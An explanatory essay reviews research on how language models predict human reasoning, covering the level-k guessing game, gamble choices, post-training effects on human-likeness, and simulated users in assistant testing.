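In the guessing game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. Economists classify players by how many steps they reason. Level-0 players pick at random, so they average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects opponents at level 1 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. With unlimited reasoning, everyone picks 0.

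The player who reasons most deeply does not necessarily win, because a good guess depends on judging how deeply the others will reason. Against level-1 players, for example, 22 is a good guess and 0 is a bad one.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) repeated 16 versions of the game that earlier researchers had run with people. Five language models each received a description of their opponents and made 50 guesses in each version. The table shows average guesses in four games with 18 players. The best guess is the number that would exactly hit the target if the other 17 players' average guess matched people's average in the original experiment.

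| | Students, half | Students, two-thirds | First-year economics students, two-thirds | Audience at game theory conferences, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best guess against them | 13.1 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.4 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 17.8 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.7 | 18.0 | 22.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.9 | 21.2 | 23.7 | 5.9 |
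| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 37.8 |

All the models except Llama guessed lower than people did. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that these models overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

The table only partly supports this conclusion. A player who wants to win should guess lower than the average player. Against students, GPT-4o guessed close to the best number, and slightly above it in two of the three games, so it slightly underestimated them. Against the conference audiences, the four models guessed 5 to 10 points too low, so they overestimated those opponents. The models also never played against real people, so "losing" is inferred from averages.

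The prompt described the model as having the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, which makes the guesses harder to interpret. A model could take this as an instruction to beat a group of students or to guess as a student would. In one answer, Claude described itself as someone with a low score on a reasoning test who goes with a first instinct. If the models were imitating people, the right answer was the average human guess, and four of the five models guessed below that in every game in the table.

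With only two players, neither needs to reason about the other. If the guesses are 30 and 60, the average is 45 and two-thirds of it is 30, so the lower guess wins. The lower of two different guesses always wins, so a player who picks 0 can't lose. None of the models consistently found this solution. Most people in an earlier experiment missed it too. Only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of professionals at conferences on economics or the psychology of decisions picked 0.

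Four of the models adjusted their guesses to the description of their opponents. When the target was half the average, Claude guessed 3.0 against people with high scores on a test of whether they check their first intuition, and 26.9 against people with low scores. GPT-4o guessed 9.8 and 22.5, respectively. Llama guessed about 47 against both groups. The four models therefore don't treat everyone as perfectly rational, although they can misjudge how far a particular group will reason.

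### Models that reason less deeply than people

In other studies, models expected too little of their opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player guessing game for money. They guessed 29 on average against other students but 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, because many expected the models to reason well or to cooperate. But ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50, the level-0 average. The students lost no money by overestimating the models, since any number below 50 would have beaten both.

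*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compared three standard models with three "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through problems step by step before answering. The standard models usually reasoned less deeply than people, while the reasoning models often reasoned as deeply as people or more deeply. OpenAI's o1 reasoned most deeply in the guessing game.

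The models did not reason that deeply in every game. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 extra units. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, 19 is the best reply to 20, and 18 is the best reply to 19. People mostly chose 18 or 17, but of the six models, only Gemini's reasoning model went as low. The others, including o1, mostly chose 19 or 20 or showed no clear pattern.

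All the models also struggled when the target in the guessing game was four-thirds of the average, so that each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 67 and then to 89. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mainly learned from texts about the usual game, in which the guesses fall. A low guess in the usual game may therefore partly reflect familiarity with it rather than a general belief that people are rational.

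*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that, among models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally played at higher levels, but the models did not change their level during play. In a game about contributing to a common fund, none of the settings tested reproduced how quickly people reduce their contributions from round to round.

### More human-like on some questions

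Bini and colleagues asked 12 models released up to 2024 to answer 16 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Six were about preferences, such as the pair about gains and losses, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. On the preference questions, larger and newer models tended to give the answers most people give, even when those answers were irrational. Claude 2 did so on one of the six questions and Claude 3 Opus on four. On the belief questions, larger and newer models tended to answer more rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten.

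Claude 3 Opus also took part in the gamble study, where it predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value in 88 per cent of problems. The two results are compatible because Bini and colleagues asked the models to choose for themselves, while Liu and colleagues asked them to predict other people's choices. The psychologists' questions are also famous, so the models may have seen the typical human answers during training, which is much less likely for thousands of obscure gambles. But Bini and colleagues' study does show that a bigger model isn't automatically more rational.

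Training in reasoning seems to matter more. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with expected value at between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people, partly because the study used gambles on which people were likely to depart from expected value. No leading model closely matched people's choices, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematics was the main cause of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models were consistently more rational when they reasoned before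 answering.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Liu and colleagues' prediction test with the leading models of 2026. Ge and colleagues come close, but they tested the models' own choices rather than the models' predictions of people's choices. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) has newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, play against opponents who reason a fixed number of steps. In some trials, the prompt describes how the opponent reasons, and in others the model has to infer it from past moves. Inferring how many steps an opponent reasons is useful for predicting people, but the opponents in this test follow a formula.

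### Training a model on human behaviour

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more generally in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people, and measured the probability a model gave to each human response.

Base models have only learned to continue text, and post-training turns them into assistants. In all three families of open models tested, post-training made the models worse at predicting people. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but among the Qwen models the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models had become better at predicting people.

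Post-trained models also tend to give less varied answers, which lowers their score when people disagree with one another. But their most likely answer also matched people's responses less often than before, which lower variety alone can't explain. The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

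Further training can also improve predictions. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model trained on an earlier collection of such experiments. On tasks not in its training data, it predicted people's behavior better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations, a gain about twice as large as the loss from reasoning training. For the gambles, Binz and Schulz showed in 2023 that a language model trained on people's choices could predict them about as well as machine-learning models built for the purpose.

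A designer should therefore probably not use the same model to advise people and to predict what they will do. An assistant should be able to identify the gamble that pays more on average, but people may choose a different one, and a predictor should predict their actual choice.

### Tired, confused and distracted users

The people in the gamble experiments could see the odds and payoffs of both options, so their choices mainly show how they weigh risks. A distracted user, by contrast, has missed something, and a tired or confused one may know what they want but ask for the wrong thing, such as telling an assistant to cancel Thursday's booking when they mean Tuesday's. A model that expects people to be sensible could look for a good reason to cancel Thursday's, but the gamble results don't measure how often models do this.

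The guessing game provides slightly more direct evidence, because Alekseenko and colleagues described some opponents as angry and others as sad. In the original experiment with people, anger made players reason less deeply and sadness had little effect. All five models guessed higher against angry opponents than against calm ones, though Llama hardly changed. But GPT-4o guessed almost as high against sad opponents (31.0) as against angry ones (32.0), up from 22.2 against calm ones. Gemini guessed slightly higher against sad opponents than against angry ones. These models seem to have oversimplified by expecting any strong emotion to impair reasoning.

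Knowing more about a person may not help much either. When Binz and colleagues gave models details such as a participant's age, education and clinical diagnoses, the models' predictions of that participant's responses hardly improved, even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Temporary states such as tiredness may be more informative than age or education, but Binz and colleagues do not report results for them.

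Tests with simulated users come closer to everyday use. Developers often test or train an assistant by having another language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that these simulated customers were politer than real ones, gave all the relevant information at the start and put up with the assistant's errors. Only 1 per cent of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 15 per cent of those from real people. Assistants completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

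*Lost in Simulation* (2026) attributed 62 per cent of the failures in conversations with real people to the users. It also found that assistants chose the right action but got its details wrong in 32 per cent of cases with simulated users. With real people, the rate ranged from 23 to 46 per cent across groups and was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single simulated user does not show this variation, much as a pedestrian predictor's average error does not show its failures with people using phones.

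None of these studies reports separate results for people known to be tired, distracted or drunk. The models simulating customers were also told to play a role, so their clarity and patience don't prove that they expect the same from real customers. But simulating customers this way can still affect how assistants behave. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants on simulated conversations still mostly use role-playing models, although a growing number of studies find these too predictable and cooperative. An assistant trained this way gets little practice with someone who leaves out half the request or gives the wrong day.
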